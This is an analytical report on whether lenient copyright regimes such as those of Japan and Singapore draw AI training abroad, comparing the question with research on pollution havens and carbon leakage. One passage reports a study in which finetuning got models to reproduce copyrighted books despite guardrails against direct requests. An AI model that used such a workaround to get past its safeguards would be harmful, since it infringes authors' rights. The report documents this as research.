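# Do Permissive Copyright Regimes Draw AI Training Away, as Pollution Havens Were Said to Draw Industry?

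## Why the place of training matters in copyright law

Copyright gives authors, and the publishers and agencies they sell their rights to, control over who may copy a work. To train models that write text or draw pictures, generative AI companies copy enormous quantities of books, news articles, photographs and computer code, usually without asking the owners. Whether that is legal depends on the country. Japan and Singapore have statutes that allow most of it. The United Kingdom allows it only for non-commercial research. In the United States, judges are deciding case by case.

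Many lawyers, companies and officials expect developers to train their models in countries with lenient copyright law and sell them everywhere else. Similarly, economists once expected factories to leave for "pollution havens", countries with weak environmental law, and others made the same kind of prediction about where companies would incorporate and which flags shipowners would choose. How well these comparisons fit AI depends on which steps in making a model involve copying and in which country each copy is made.

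### From web page to weights

A developer begins by collecting text or images with crawlers, programs that automatically fetch web pages and store their contents on a server. In *Location Is All You Need*, the intellectual property lawyer Mattias Rättzén (2024) goes through the sources that OpenAI used for GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They included Wikipedia, Common Crawl (a huge public archive of web pages), and a collection that OpenAI itself scraped from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on more than 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Later models use far more. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, according to the law professor Matthew Sag (2025) in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*.

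Developers then clean the data by removing junk and abusive material, stripping out personal data and converting everything to one format. A cleaned file seldom matches the original page exactly, but an infringing copy doesn't have to be exact or readable. Rättzén points out that an encrypted copy still infringes.

During training, the computer loads the stored text, turns the tokens into numbers and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. It compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one token affects another, so that the next predictions are slightly better. It repeats this across the whole collection. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Image models learn differently but need the pictures just as much. Stable Diffusion, from the British company Stability AI, learned by adding noise to pictures and then removing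 it. When training ends, the developer has a file of weights, and the model runs on that file without needing the collected works again.

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their works "in any manner or form", which plainly covers downloading and storing a work for a dataset. EU law exempts some temporary copies, but the EU's Court of Justice has limited the exemption to copies that have no economic value of their own and that the machine deletes automatically, such as those a web browser makes. Eleonora Rosati (2025) notes in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training* that lawyers generally accept that this exemption would hardly cover AI training. She also cites the US Copyright Office's conclusion that training itself, and not just building the dataset, involves reproduction. *Position* (2026),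 a paper on whether developers can cure infringement after the fact, starts from the same premise.

It is much less clear whether the finished weights are also a copy, and courts have split. DLA Piper's *Can AI training result in copyright infringement?* (2026) describes a German case in which the court held that a model has stored song lyrics if a simple prompt makes it reproduce them, and that the exceptions covering the preparation of training data do not excuse this. The English High Court found that Stable Diffusion neither stored nor reproduced any copyright works. Both rulings were under appeal in April 2026.

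The technical evidence doesn't settle how much of its training data a model holds. When researchers ran 100,000 randomly chosen user captions through Stable Diffusion, about 1,200 produced images similar enough to training images to suggest copying. That rate is low, but how often a model reproduces training data in ordinary use may be a poor guide to how much it holds. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found in experiments that finetuning, a further round of training on a small set of examples, got models to reproduce passages from copyrighted books despite the guardrails that block direct requests. Some of those books were by authors who were not in the finetuning set.

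The dispute matters for geography because the first copies stay on the developer's servers. These are the downloads, the cleaned dataset and whatever the machines load during training. Only the weights go to customers.

### Which country's law applies

An author holds a separate copyright in each country, and under the principle of territoriality each country's law governs only acts done there. The EU's Court of Justice said in 2005 that "domestic law can only penalize conduct engaged in within national territory". So before a court can find infringement, it has to decide where the act took place.

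Some acts are hard to place in a single country. A broadcast leaves one country and arrives in another, and both can claim it. Copying is easier to place. If a developer copies a file on a server in country A, then on Rättzén's account the reproduction happens in A. Questions about the ethics and economics of AI training can therefore depend on where the data centre is.

The place of training became a problem for the photo agency Getty Images when it sued Stability AI in London. Stability is a British company, and some of its employees and contractors were in Britain. But its witnesses testified that all the work had taken place on cloud servers abroad and that nobody had downloaded a training dataset onto British machines. According to DLA Piper, Getty could not prove otherwise and, during the trial, dropped the part of its case about training. The English courts therefore never ruled on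 whether a person in London who instructs a foreign server to copy something commits an act in London.

American appeals courts have disagreed on a question close to whether a company can infringe copyright at home by ordering training abroad. In 1988 the Second Circuit ruled that US law can reach foreign copying if an infringement in the US made it possible. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit held that merely authorising, from within the US, the distribution of infringing copies abroad did not breach US copyright. Rättzén thinks the Ninth Circuit's approach fits training better, because the copying happens entirely on the server and courts usually judge a person who helps or orders an infringement by the law that applies to the infringement itself. Under that rule, ordering the copying is lawful if the copying is legal where the server is located.

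Judges may not always be so restrained. They have stretched territorial limits before, when a company could have avoided the law just by moving its computers. In a British patent case over blood tests, the defendant had part of the patented method carried out abroad and sent the results to customers in Britain. The judge still found infringement, because otherwise it would have been "far too easy" to avoid such patents by moving the computing offshore. That was patent law, and the blood samples came from Britain, so a developer with no British inputs would have a better argument. DLA Piper suggests that location may matter less in China, where an owner whose works have Chinese protection may be able to sue even over training done elsewhere.

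Rättzén argues that a developer's position is much stronger if it moves its staff and business operations along with its servers, because the copying then has no connection to any stricter country.

Territoriality also applies to each copy separately, and different organisations in different countries may make the copies for a single model. The dataset behind Stable Diffusion came from LAION, a non-profit whose copying German courts have judged under German law. Stability's own training copies fall under the law of the country where its servers were. A developer that wants to rely on lenient law needs it at every stage of copying, including when it takes over someone else's dataset.

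### What the main regimes allow

Some countries have passed a text and data mining (TDM) exception, which lets people copy works so that software can analyse them. The exception may let owners opt their works out, which is legally called a reservation of rights. Other countries rely on fair use, a defence under which a court weighs the circumstances of each case. The Berne Convention lets countries set their own exceptions within the limits of the "three-step test": an exception must cover only certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

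The table follows the accounts of Rättzén, Rosati and DLA Piper.

| Rule | Purpose covered | Lawful access needed? | Opt-out | What keeps it from being unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Copyright Act, Article 30-4 | Data analysis and other uses that do not aim at "enjoying" the work, commercial or not | No such condition in the article | None | Fails if enjoyment is also a purpose, or if the use unreasonably prejudices the owner |
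| Singapore: Copyright Act 2021, section 244 | Computational data analysis, including using works as examples to improve a program, commercial or not | Yes; getting round a paywall or breaching a database's terms defeats it | None | Excludes pirated sources if the developer knew, or in the case of flagrant pirate sites should have known |
| EU: 2019 Directive, Article 3 | Scientific research | Yes | None | Open only to research organisations and cultural heritage institutions |
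| EU: 2019 Directive, Article 4 | Any purpose, by anyone | Yes | Yes | Works whose owners opt out need a licence; courts have yet to settle whether it covers training itself |
| UK: Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, section 29A | Research for a non-commercial purpose | Yes | None | No commercial use, and no passing the copies on to others |
| US: fair use, section 107 of the Copyright Act | Any purpose, if the court finds the use fair | Not in the statute, though a judge has held that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use | None | Four factors, weighed case by case, including harm to the market for the work |
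| Israel: fair use, as read in a 2022 Ministry of Justice opinion | Listed purposes such as research and private study, which the ministry takes to include machine learning | Not in the statute | None | The opinion does not bind courts, and it doubts systems built to imitate their inputs |

This report calls a country a permissive jurisdiction if its law allows copying for all or most AI training without the copyright owner's permission. Japan and Singapore fit this definition, as does Israel if its courts follow the ministry. The United States may or may not: *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) lists two 2025 rulings in favour of developers and a September 2026 appeal ruling against the maker of a legal research tool. The EU falls in between, since its general exception applies only until an owner objects. The UK clearly does not fit, and Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in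 can-kicking* (2026) confirms that commercial training there will still require a licence. Australia and India also have no exception that would help a commercial developer.

Even lenient rules have limits. Japan's exception, the one people most often describe as a free pass, may not cover collecting works in order to generate similar material. The country's Agency for Cultural Affairs advised in 2024 that this could involve a purpose of enjoyment, and so risk infringement. Its examples were certain kinds of finetuning and "overfitting", where a developer deliberately trains a model so heavily on a few works that it reproduces them. Copying an author's general style remains allowed. Singapore's exception is so broad, with no way for owners to object, that Rättzén wonders whether it passes the three-step test, at least where the resulting model competes with the works it learned from. A country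 that fails the test can face a dispute at the World Trade Organization, although a panel there has interpreted the test for copyright only once, in 2000.

The Israeli ministry's opinion rests partly on the premise that training could not damage a licensing market because none existed. That premise is now harder to defend, because by 2024 OpenAI had signed deals with the Associated Press, the Financial Times and several others.

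In the EU, the difficulty lies mostly in the details of Article 4. A photographer sued LAION over pictures from a website whose terms, in ordinary language, forbade this kind of use. The Hamburg appeal court ruled in December 2025 that these terms were not a valid opt-out, because an opt-out for online works has to be machine-readable and he couldn't show that his was. The court limited its ruling to the preparation of data. Whether Article 4 covers the training that follows is still open, and Rosati argues that data mining and AI training are different things.

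The prediction that developers will relocate depends on a real gap between copyright regimes, and scholars disagree about its size. Rosati concludes that no exception or open-ended defence anywhere fully covers unlicensed training, so developers will end up needing licences whatever they do. Sag and Yu (2025), in *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training*, find that countries are converging on rules that allow such copying in some circumstances, which they call a "race to the middle". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Global Copyright Risks for AI Training* (2025), which compares the EU, the US, Japan and China, also finds agreement on the principle of an exception but not on its conditions, and rates the risk in the US as surprisingly high. On all three accounts, developers face some legal risk everywhere, but less in some places than in others. The gap is widest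 between Japan or Singapore and the UK, and anyone who expects wholesale flight from copyright is probably assuming a larger gap than the statutes support.

### Who says developers will move

The best-known version of the claim comes from OpenAI's *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection*. The company was responding to a consultation on AI and intellectual property that the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO, 2019) ran from October 2019 to January 2020. OpenAI spends most of the thirteen pages arguing that training is fair use, but in one sentence it warns that copyright barriers would have "disastrous ramifications" and could "drive innovation to a foreign jurisdiction with relaxed copyright constraints".

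People often cite this as OpenAI's own admission, as Rättzén does, but the words come from a 2017 article by the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel, which OpenAI footnotes. OpenAI never says in the comment that it would move. The quotation is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted the patent office to worry about than of what OpenAI planned.

Rättzén makes the fullest argument for why the place of training matters. Training needs data on servers and people working with computers, and he writes that "both can be relocated almost anywhere with little difficulty". A developer can copy freely and train a model in one country, then sell it in another that would have forbidden the copying. He calls this a loophole in the international copyright system and thinks it "may only be a matter of time" before companies use it, though he reports that he had seen no case of this as of 2024.

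Sag makes the most definite prediction. In comments to the White House science office in March 2025, he wrote that if American courts ruled against developers, "they will simply push AI innovation overseas", and he named Singapore, Israel and Japan as destinations. His reason is that trained models are portable. A company could keep the model on a foreign server and let Americans use it from there, or bring the finished weights home, because in his view weights hold general patterns and are not copies of anything. Bringing the weights home depends on that view. If courts elsewhere follow the German lyrics ruling, importing a model would also import infringing copies, and offering the service to customers there from a foreign server would come into question too.

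According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a survey of British AI regulation, copyright owners face a practical problem because a developer could train a model abroad and export it to the UK. A commentator in Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* predicts that strict British law will only "move the issue elsewhere".

Sceptics think the threat to move AI training abroad is mostly talk. IPWatchdog's *Is AI's Copyright World Flat, or Will AI Flatten the Copyright World?*, an opinion article on a site for intellectual property professionals, asks whether moving training is a workable way to cut copyright risk or only a "theoretical argument" meant to sway legislators. It argues that a company with worldwide business will have to respect copyright in each country where it is active, as it already must with privacy and consumer safety law. Business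 customers and their insurers may also hesitate over a tool whose main legal merit is that it was trained abroad.

The comparison with privacy law is the weak part of the sceptics' argument. Europe's privacy rules reach foreign companies because legislators wrote them to. Ordinary copyright law has no equivalent, and the EU has only recently begun to supply one for AI models. The sceptics may well be right about how companies will behave, but this argument assumes the point in dispute. Their suspicion about motives is better supported. By 2025 OpenAI was urging the US government to preserve its models' access to copyrighted material so as to "avoid forfeiting our AI lead" to China, in a submission that PC Gamer's *If you don't let us scrape copyrighted content we will lose out* covered with some sarcasm. That prediction differs from the one in the earlier comment, because Chinese developers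 could overtake American ones without any American company moving its training.

Nearly everyone in the argument has something at stake. OpenAI is a defendant in copyright suits and gains if legislators believe that strict rules are futile. Sag, an academic, has long held that training is fair use, and he wanted Congress to step in if the courts disagreed. The Copyright Alliance, which published *Five Problems with Foreign Government AI Copyright Proposals*, represents owners, who gain if legislators think that lenient exceptions abroad rest on mistakes. These interests don't make anyone wrong. The claim that permissive regimes draw training away is also less one-sided than the sceptics suggest, because people who want stricter rules use it too. Rättzén uses it to argue for a new international treaty. The European Parliament, as quoted in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative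 AI* (2026), concluded that territoriality "must be adapted" so that EU law covers European content even when the training happens abroad.

Sag and OpenAI treat the United States as the country that stands to lose AI training, while some developers, according to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, already treat it as the "training haven". Both views can be right at different times, depending on what American judges decide.

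### Two claims about havens and two ways to move

The debate over factories taught economists to distinguish two versions of the claim that lax rules attract industry. Under the *pollution haven effect*, stricter rules in one place shift some activity to places with laxer rules, other things being equal. The *pollution haven hypothesis* is the much stronger claim that lax rules are a main determinant of where an industry settles.

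An example with invented numbers shows how the effect can exist even if the hypothesis is false. Suppose that copyright adds $3 million to a $100 million training run in Britain and nothing in Singapore. If the two countries were otherwise identical, some developers would move to Singapore. Now suppose that electricity and chips for the same run cost $10 million more in Singapore. Most developers stay in Britain. A few who have access to cheap power in Singapore still leave because of copyright, so the effect is real, but a map of the industry would mostly show where power and chips are cheap. Detecting the effect therefore requires comparing places that are alike except for their rules, while testing the hypothesis requires estimating how much the rules explain about where training takes place overall.

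Sobel writes that strict copyright "could" drive innovation abroad, which fits the modest claim. Sag predicts that adverse rulings will push it overseas, which is close to the strong claim, at least for the United States.

Relocation can also be either physical or legal. *Physical relocation* means moving the activity itself, whether plant, machines, people or computation. *Legal relocation* means changing the law that governs an activity, through a new registration, seat or flag, while the activity stays where it was. Because copyright law is territorial, legal relocation does very little for an AI developer. A company that registers in Singapore and goes on training in Oregon is still copying in Oregon. Location mattered in Stability's case too, since it stayed a British company with people in Britain and its defence depended on where the servers were.

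A developer therefore has to move something physical, though it may not be much. It can rent machines in a permissive country and leave its headquarters, most of its engineers and all of its customers in place. Its crawlers can download the works directly to the foreign servers, so only instructions have to be sent out and a file of weights brought back. A manufacturer who wants to benefit from another country's environmental law, by contrast, has to build a factory there.

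## Factories: how far lax environmental rules moved industry

A manufacturer thinking of leaving has to weigh what it would save on environmental compliance against everything it would lose. It moves when

saving from laxer rules > cost of moving + location advantages lost + border charges

All four terms are yearly amounts. The cost of moving is the price of the new plant, minus what the old one sells for, spread over the years the new plant will run. Location advantages include skilled workers, reliable power, nearby suppliers and a short trip to the customer. Border charges apply when the firm's goods enter the country where it sells them. If the firm moves abroad and keeps its customers, that is often the country it has just left.

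Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a steel mill sells $1 billion of steel a year. Environmental rules cost it $20 million a year at home and would cost $8 million abroad, so moving would save $12 million a year. The new mill would cost $400 million more than the old site is worth, or $20 million a year over twenty years, ignoring interest. Freight, weaker power supply and less experienced workers would add $15 million a year, after subtracting the savings on wages. A 1 percent tariff on steel shipped back home would add another $10 million. Moving would therefore cost $45 million a year to save $12 million, so the company stays.

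Suppose instead that the old mill is worn out and the company has to build a new one somewhere. It now pays for construction wherever it goes, so the cost of moving more or less disappears and the total falls to $25 million. The company still stays, because leaving would save money only if home compliance costs rose above $33 million, or 3.3 percent of sales.

A small workshop, by contrast, can gain by moving. Suppose it sells $20 million of goods a year and would save $1.2 million a year by escaping a strict rule on fumes. A new shed would cost it $250,000 a year and freight $400,000, with no tariff, so moving would save it $550,000 a year.

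If the foreign site is cheaper to run for other reasons, the location term is negative, and the firm may leave whatever the environmental rules are. Counting such a firm as driven out by regulation would be a mistake. Rules change the decision only for firms that are already nearly indifferent between staying and leaving, and much of the research on pollution havens is aimed at estimating how many such firms there are. The inequality also applies to AI training, though the sizes of its terms are very different.

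### Why capital and skills can outweigh regulation

Economists have a theory of why polluting industry might stay in countries with strict environmental rules even if firms are willing to move. *Trade, Growth and the Environment* (Copeland and Taylor, 2003) sets it out in a model of two regions, a rich North and a poor South. Each uses capital and labour to make a clean good and a dirty good. The dirty good, like steel or chemicals, needs more capital per worker. Firms pay for each unit of pollution, through a tax or permits, and can pollute less by diverting some of their capital and labour to cleaning up.

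The model gives output of the dirty good as

x = z^α × F^(1−α)

where z is pollution, F is what the firm's capital and labour could produce if it did no cleaning up, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Under this formula, pollution charges always take up a share α of the value of output. It also follows that the cost of making one unit is proportional to τ^α × c^(1−α), where τ is the price of pollution and c is the cost of the capital and labour behind one unit of F.

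Suppose pollution charges are 2 percent of the value of output, a plausible figure, so α in the second expression is 0.02. If the North charges ten times as much for pollution as the South, its costs are only about 4.7 percent higher, because 10^0.02 is roughly 1.047. Capital and skilled labour that are 5 percent cheaper in the North would offset the whole difference. This result depends on α being small and on firms being able to cut pollution when its price rises. If α were 0.2, the same tenfold gap would raise costs by 58 percent, and hardly any advantage in capital or skills could offset that.

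Copeland and Taylor consider two simplified cases. In the first, North and South have the same ratio of capital to skill-adjusted labour, but the North is richer and so chooses stricter rules. The South then specialises in the dirty good and becomes a pollution haven. In the second, the rules are identical but the North has more capital per worker, so the North specialises in the dirty good. Real rich countries have both stricter rules and more capital per worker, so the two effects oppose each other. If the effect of capital is larger, trade moves dirty production towards the region with stricter rules. Their earlier paper, *A Simple Model of Trade, Capital Mobility, and the Environment* (1997), concludes that free trade between a rich, capital-abundant North and a poor, labour-abundant South lowers world pollution.

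Workers' skills also affect where industry locates. In 1993, the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger studied the likely effects of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and found that the United States had its comparative advantage in industries that rely heavily on machinery and trained workers. They expected the agreement to push Mexico towards low-skilled manufacturing, which was presumably cleaner.

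The historical trend looks more consistent with pollution havens. According to the trade economists Patrick Low and Alexander Yeats, North America's share of world trade in pollution-intensive products fell from 21 to 14 percent between 1965 and 1988, while Southeast Asia's rose from 3.4 to 8.4 percent. Several research teams took such figures as signs that strict rules in rich countries were displacing polluting industry.

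Copeland and Taylor's rival explanation is that poorer countries were accumulating capital in these decades, and countries with more capital make more steel. Dirty goods should have become more expensive if stricter rules in the North were driving production out, but cheaper if new mills in the South were adding to supply. Between 1965 and 2000, the inflation-adjusted American prices of the dirtiest industries' products were flat or falling, except for pulp and paper. The developing countries most open to trade also ended up with cleaner industries than the closed ones, the reverse of what the haven story implies. And in 1988 more than 90 percent of dirty production was still in the OECD, whose members were mostly rich countries. Prices can fall for other reasons, such as better technology, and the two economists call their own account only suggestive, but I think anyone who still believes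 that lax rules drove the trend has to explain the prices.

### Why the early studies found little

By the mid-1990s, most of the considerable evidence on whether regulation hurt American industry pointed to small effects or none. Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995) surveyed this work in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* and found little support for the fear of a large loss.

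The simplest reason is that compliance was cheap for most firms. The table gives American figures for 1991 from Jaffe and colleagues.

| Industry | Yearly cost of pollution control, as % of sales | Pollution control, as % of new capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Petroleum and coal products | 1.80 | 24.8 |
| Primary metals | 1.51 | 11.5 |
| Chemicals | 1.38 | 12.9 |
| Paper | 1.27 | 13.7 |
| Machinery, except electrical | 0.24 | 1.8 |
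| Printing and publishing | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| All manufacturing | 0.62 | 7.5 |

These are the costs of complying at home, and a firm that moves saves only the difference between them and the costs of complying abroad. That difference was small for a move to another rich country. By one set of figures, West Germany spent 1.6 percent of its national income on pollution control in 1990, and the United States spent 1.4 percent.

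But the table probably understates what rules cost a polluter, because it counts spending and not lost efficiency. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found that polluting plants that survived under strict air rules were about 2.6 percent less productive than they would otherwise have been. For a firm with thin margins, that loss may matter more than the cost of the equipment. The survey figures also leave out delay and litigation. Jaffe and colleagues warn that only two of the studies they reviewed allowed for differences in regulatory climate.

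Most of the early studies compared industries or countries at a single moment. Grossman and Krueger tested whether US imports from Mexico in 1987 were higher in industries with high pollution costs. Labour intensity mattered a lot, but pollution costs made almost no difference, although Mexico was next door and its environmental law was much laxer. James Tobey compared 23 countries' exports in five polluting industries and found that the strictness of a country's environmental rules had no detectable effect in any of those industries. Other economists studied where companies built new plants within the United States, including car assembly plants, and mostly found that environmental rules had effects that were tiny or too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

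Tobey's paper is weak evidence that regulation doesn't matter, though it became a standard citation for that view. Copeland and Taylor point out that he estimated so many coefficients from so few countries that 55 of the 65 were statistically insignificant. Most of those were for natural resources, capital and labour, which nobody doubts are important to trade. His test would probably have missed an effect of regulation even if there was one.

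Jaffe and colleagues also thought that some firms chose not to exploit lax rules. Multinationals were reluctant to build substandard plants abroad, especially after the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Even local firms in developing countries often installed more pollution control than the law required. But a US government survey found that some furniture makers in California had moved their factories to Mexico after the state tightened its limits on paints and solvents.

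### Strict rules appear where industry already is

The comparisons also had a flaw that would have hidden an effect no matter how good the data were. Governments tend to write strict environmental rules where there is a lot of pollution, which is where polluting industry is doing well.

Strict environmental rules can drive industry away and still be most common where industry is concentrated, because pollution can lead residents to demand them. Suppose one state has a deep river, cheap coal and twenty steel mills, and its residents, tired of the smoke, vote for strict rules, while another state has neither mills nor rules. A researcher who compares the two states may conclude that strict rules do steel no harm, even if the rules are driving away a quarter of the mills the first state would otherwise have. Economists call regulation *endogenous* when the thing it is supposed to affect also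 helps determine it.

Permanent features of an industry can mislead in the same way. Cement is dirty to make and expensive to ship, so cement makers face high pollution costs and little foreign competition. Anyone who ignores freight will see high pollution costs alongside low imports and might conclude that those costs don't hurt domestic producers, or even help them. Governments can also make the effect harder to measure, since they may relax the rules for a polluting industry to help firms that are losing out to imports.

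Arik Levinson studied the taxes that American states charge on hazardous waste from other states. In the raw figures, the states with the highest taxes took in the most waste, presumably because states that already received a lot of it were the ones with reason to tax it. When he allowed for this, higher taxes strongly reduced shipments.

The chemical industry seems to have had the same effect on studies of trade. Joseph Kalt found no significant link between rising pollution costs and falling net exports across 78 American industries between 1967 and 1977. He did find one among manufacturers alone, and it grew stronger when he excluded chemicals, a heavily regulated industry that exported very successfully.

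Economists responded by following the same places or industries over time, which removes the effect of things that don't change, such as a river or high freight costs. They also looked for rules set from outside the area, or for an *instrument*, something that affects how strict the rules are but has no other influence on the industry.

### What happened to investment and plants

Wolfgang Keller and Levinson (2002) used the first of these methods on foreign companies' investment in American states from 1977 to 1994. They measured strictness by what firms in each state spent on pollution control per unit of output, adjusted so that a state full of refineries wouldn't look strict merely because refineries spend a lot everywhere. When they pooled all the states and years, investment seemed, if anything, higher where pollution control cost more, as the older studies had found. But when they compared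 each state with itself over time, doubling a state's pollution costs reduced foreign investment by about 10 percent. Later work with more flexible statistical methods found generally smaller effects that varied by state.

The Clean Air Act gave researchers something closer to an experiment. Since the early 1970s the federal government has set national limits on several air pollutants, and each year it classes every county as meeting or failing each limit. In a failing, or *nonattainment*, county, a polluting plant that expands must install the best available control equipment. Since 1977 it has also had to offset any extra emissions with cuts elsewhere in the county. The rules are much looser in counties that meet the limits. Because the limits are national and wind can carry pollution for hundreds of miles, some counties fail for reasons that have little to do with their own factories.

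Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson found that, in polluting industries, counties that failed federal air-quality standards got 26 to 45 percent fewer new plants than counties that met them. This was a large effect, since other recent studies had generally found none.

*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) extended the approach to existing plants, using 1.75 million plant records from the manufacturing censuses of 1967 to 1987. Greenstone could compare a polluting plant with a clean one in the same failing county, to control for local recessions, and with polluting plants in passing counties, to control for national slumps in steel or oil. He could also compare the same plant in years when its county passed and years when it failed.

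Michael Greenstone estimates that from 1972 to 1987, counties that failed federal air-quality standards lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output in polluting industries, relative to counties that passed. The lost jobs equaled 3.4 percent of manufacturing employment. Losses were heaviest at plants that emitted several pollutants. Read literally, his figures imply that a pulp and paper mill in a county that failed the standards for all four pollutants he studied would lose almost 29 percent of its workers in five years.

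The plausible range for jobs runs from about 118,000 to over a million, and the ranges for capital and output include zero. The estimates could also be biased if a factory boom caused a county to fail air-quality standards and would have faded anyway. Greenstone adjusted for each plant's earlier growth and got much the same answer.

Greenstone's study can't show how many of the 590,000 jobs went abroad, and some of them probably moved to the next county. Such moves also inflate the estimate, because if 100 jobs leave a failing county for a passing one, the gap between the two widens by 200 while the country loses none. If every job had moved this way, failing counties would have lost half as many jobs as estimated, and the country would have lost none. Greenstone doubts that such moves explain the whole estimate, since heavy plants are expensive to move and a county that passes now may fail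 later. His study is therefore good evidence that strict local rules shrink polluting industry locally, but rather weak evidence about moves to other countries.

Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. She compared firms that had most of their polluting plants in failing counties with firms that did not, controlling for firm characteristics and industry trends. Regulation caused the affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by about 9 percent. But they didn't shift their investment especially towards developing countries, as you would expect if lax rules were attracting them. Regulation can push a company abroad without sending it to a pollution haven, as when a company that can't get a permit in Ohio expands in Canada or Germany.

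### What happened to trade

Trade researchers also found a larger effect once they had dealt with the bias. In *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, Levinson and Taylor (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports (imports minus exports) grew most in the industries whose pollution costs had risen most. In the 20 industries that regulation hit hardest, they attribute to regulation an increase in net imports equal to more than half of the total growth in trade over the period. In an early version of the paper, simple comparisons had shown almost no relationship between pollution costs and net imports, and the relationship emerged only when they used instruments for pollution costs.

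Instruments can also produce implausible estimates. Josh Ederington and Jenny Minier (2003) found that a rise of one percentage point in pollution costs increased imports' share of the market by about half a point when they treated regulation as given. When they allowed for regulation responding to imports, the estimate rose to around 30 percent, which Copeland and Taylor call "unbelievably large". The direction of the effect is now fairly secure, but its size depends heavily on the method.

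Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, examined whether averaging across all industries and trading partners hid an effect of pollution costs on trade. Across 382 American industries from 1978 to 1992, a 20 percent rise in an industry's pollution costs went with a rise of less than 1 percent in net imports, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they split the trade by partner, they found no effect for other OECD countries, which makes sense if those countries had similar rules or would soon adopt them. For poorer countries, the same rise in costs went with a rise of about 4 percent in net imports.

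They also sorted industries by how easily they could move, based on the cost of shipping the product, the money tied up in plants, and how much firms gain from being near others in the same trade. Cement plants are hard to move because cement is expensive to ship, paperboard mills because they are expensive to build, and carpet mills because they benefit from being near one another. The industries with the highest pollution costs were among the hardest to move, which helps explain why the average effect looks so small. Among polluting industries that are *footloose*, meaning easy to relocate, higher pollution costs did raise imports significantly.

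According to *Pollution Havens* (2022), a paper from the Smith School at Oxford University, the American trade studies measure changes in US net imports but don't consider how or where US policy raises production and pollution abroad. A rise in imports is consistent with a pollution haven but doesn't identify one.

Recyclers melt down car batteries to recover the lead, which releases some of it into the air. In 2009 a new American limit on airborne lead took effect, ten times stricter than the old one. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) found that airborne lead then fell sharply near the affected American plants, most of which were battery recyclers. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, and Mexican recyclers increased production relative to comparable industries.

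The researchers then compared babies born within two miles of the Mexican plants with babies born slightly farther away. Birth outcomes got worse close to the plants. The NBER's *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico* (2021), a summary of an earlier draft, mentions a rise in low birthweight.

This is about as clear a pollution haven effect as anyone has found, and it fits the inequality well. The new limit was expensive for this one industry, Mexico already had recycling plants, and used batteries have to travel to a recycler anyway. Few polluting industries meet all three conditions. When Tanaka and colleagues began, decades of research had found little evidence that tighter rules in rich countries pushed dirty production into poor ones.

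### Carbon prices and the EU border charge

Whether industry relocates matters more for policy when the pollutant is carbon dioxide. A lead smelter that moves at least leaves cleaner air near the old site, but a cement works that moves to escape a carbon price warms the climate as much as before, or possibly more if the new plant is less efficient. Economists call this *carbon leakage*.

Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2015) looked for leakage after the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, under which most rich countries accepted limits on their emissions and developing countries didn't. They calculated how much carbon went into making the goods that each pair of countries traded, and compared the amounts before and after one country in the pair took on a Kyoto limit. Countries with limits increased the carbon in their imports from countries without them by about 8 percent, and each unit of those imports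 became about 3 percent more carbon-intensive. This is evidence of leakage, but China joined the World Trade Organization at almost the same time as many countries ratified Kyoto, and the two effects are hard to separate.

Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) found no evidence of leakage from the EU's emissions trading system, meaning that European manufacturing sectors with higher carbon costs had lost trade to the rest of the world compared with sectors where carbon cost little. Since 2005, the system has required power stations and heavy industry to have a tradable allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit.

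The two results conflict less than they seem to. Aichele and Felbermayr used Kyoto commitments to stand for everything a country did about emissions, including taxes and energy policy, and measured all the carbon in trade. Naegele and Zaklan measured one scheme in its early years, when it cost industry very little. Allowance prices fell almost to zero in 2007, and governments gave manufacturers most of their allowances free. A firm that closed its European plant would generally stop receiving them, so free allowances also rewarded staying. In the inequality, the saving from leaving was small, and the EU had added a cost to leaving. I don't think this early evidence tells us much about a carbon price of €70 or €80 a tonne with no free allowances, which is where the EU is heading.

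The EU responded with a charge on imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, called the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Importers have to hand over certificates for the carbon emitted in making the goods, at a price tied to that of EU allowances, and can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. If making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and an allowance costs €75, the importer would owe €150 once the charge is fully in force, the same as a European mill with the same emissions. A mill that moved out of the EU would therefore save nothing on carbon for the steel it kept selling there. The charge is a condition of selling into the EU, and lawmakers have since looked for equivalents for AI models.

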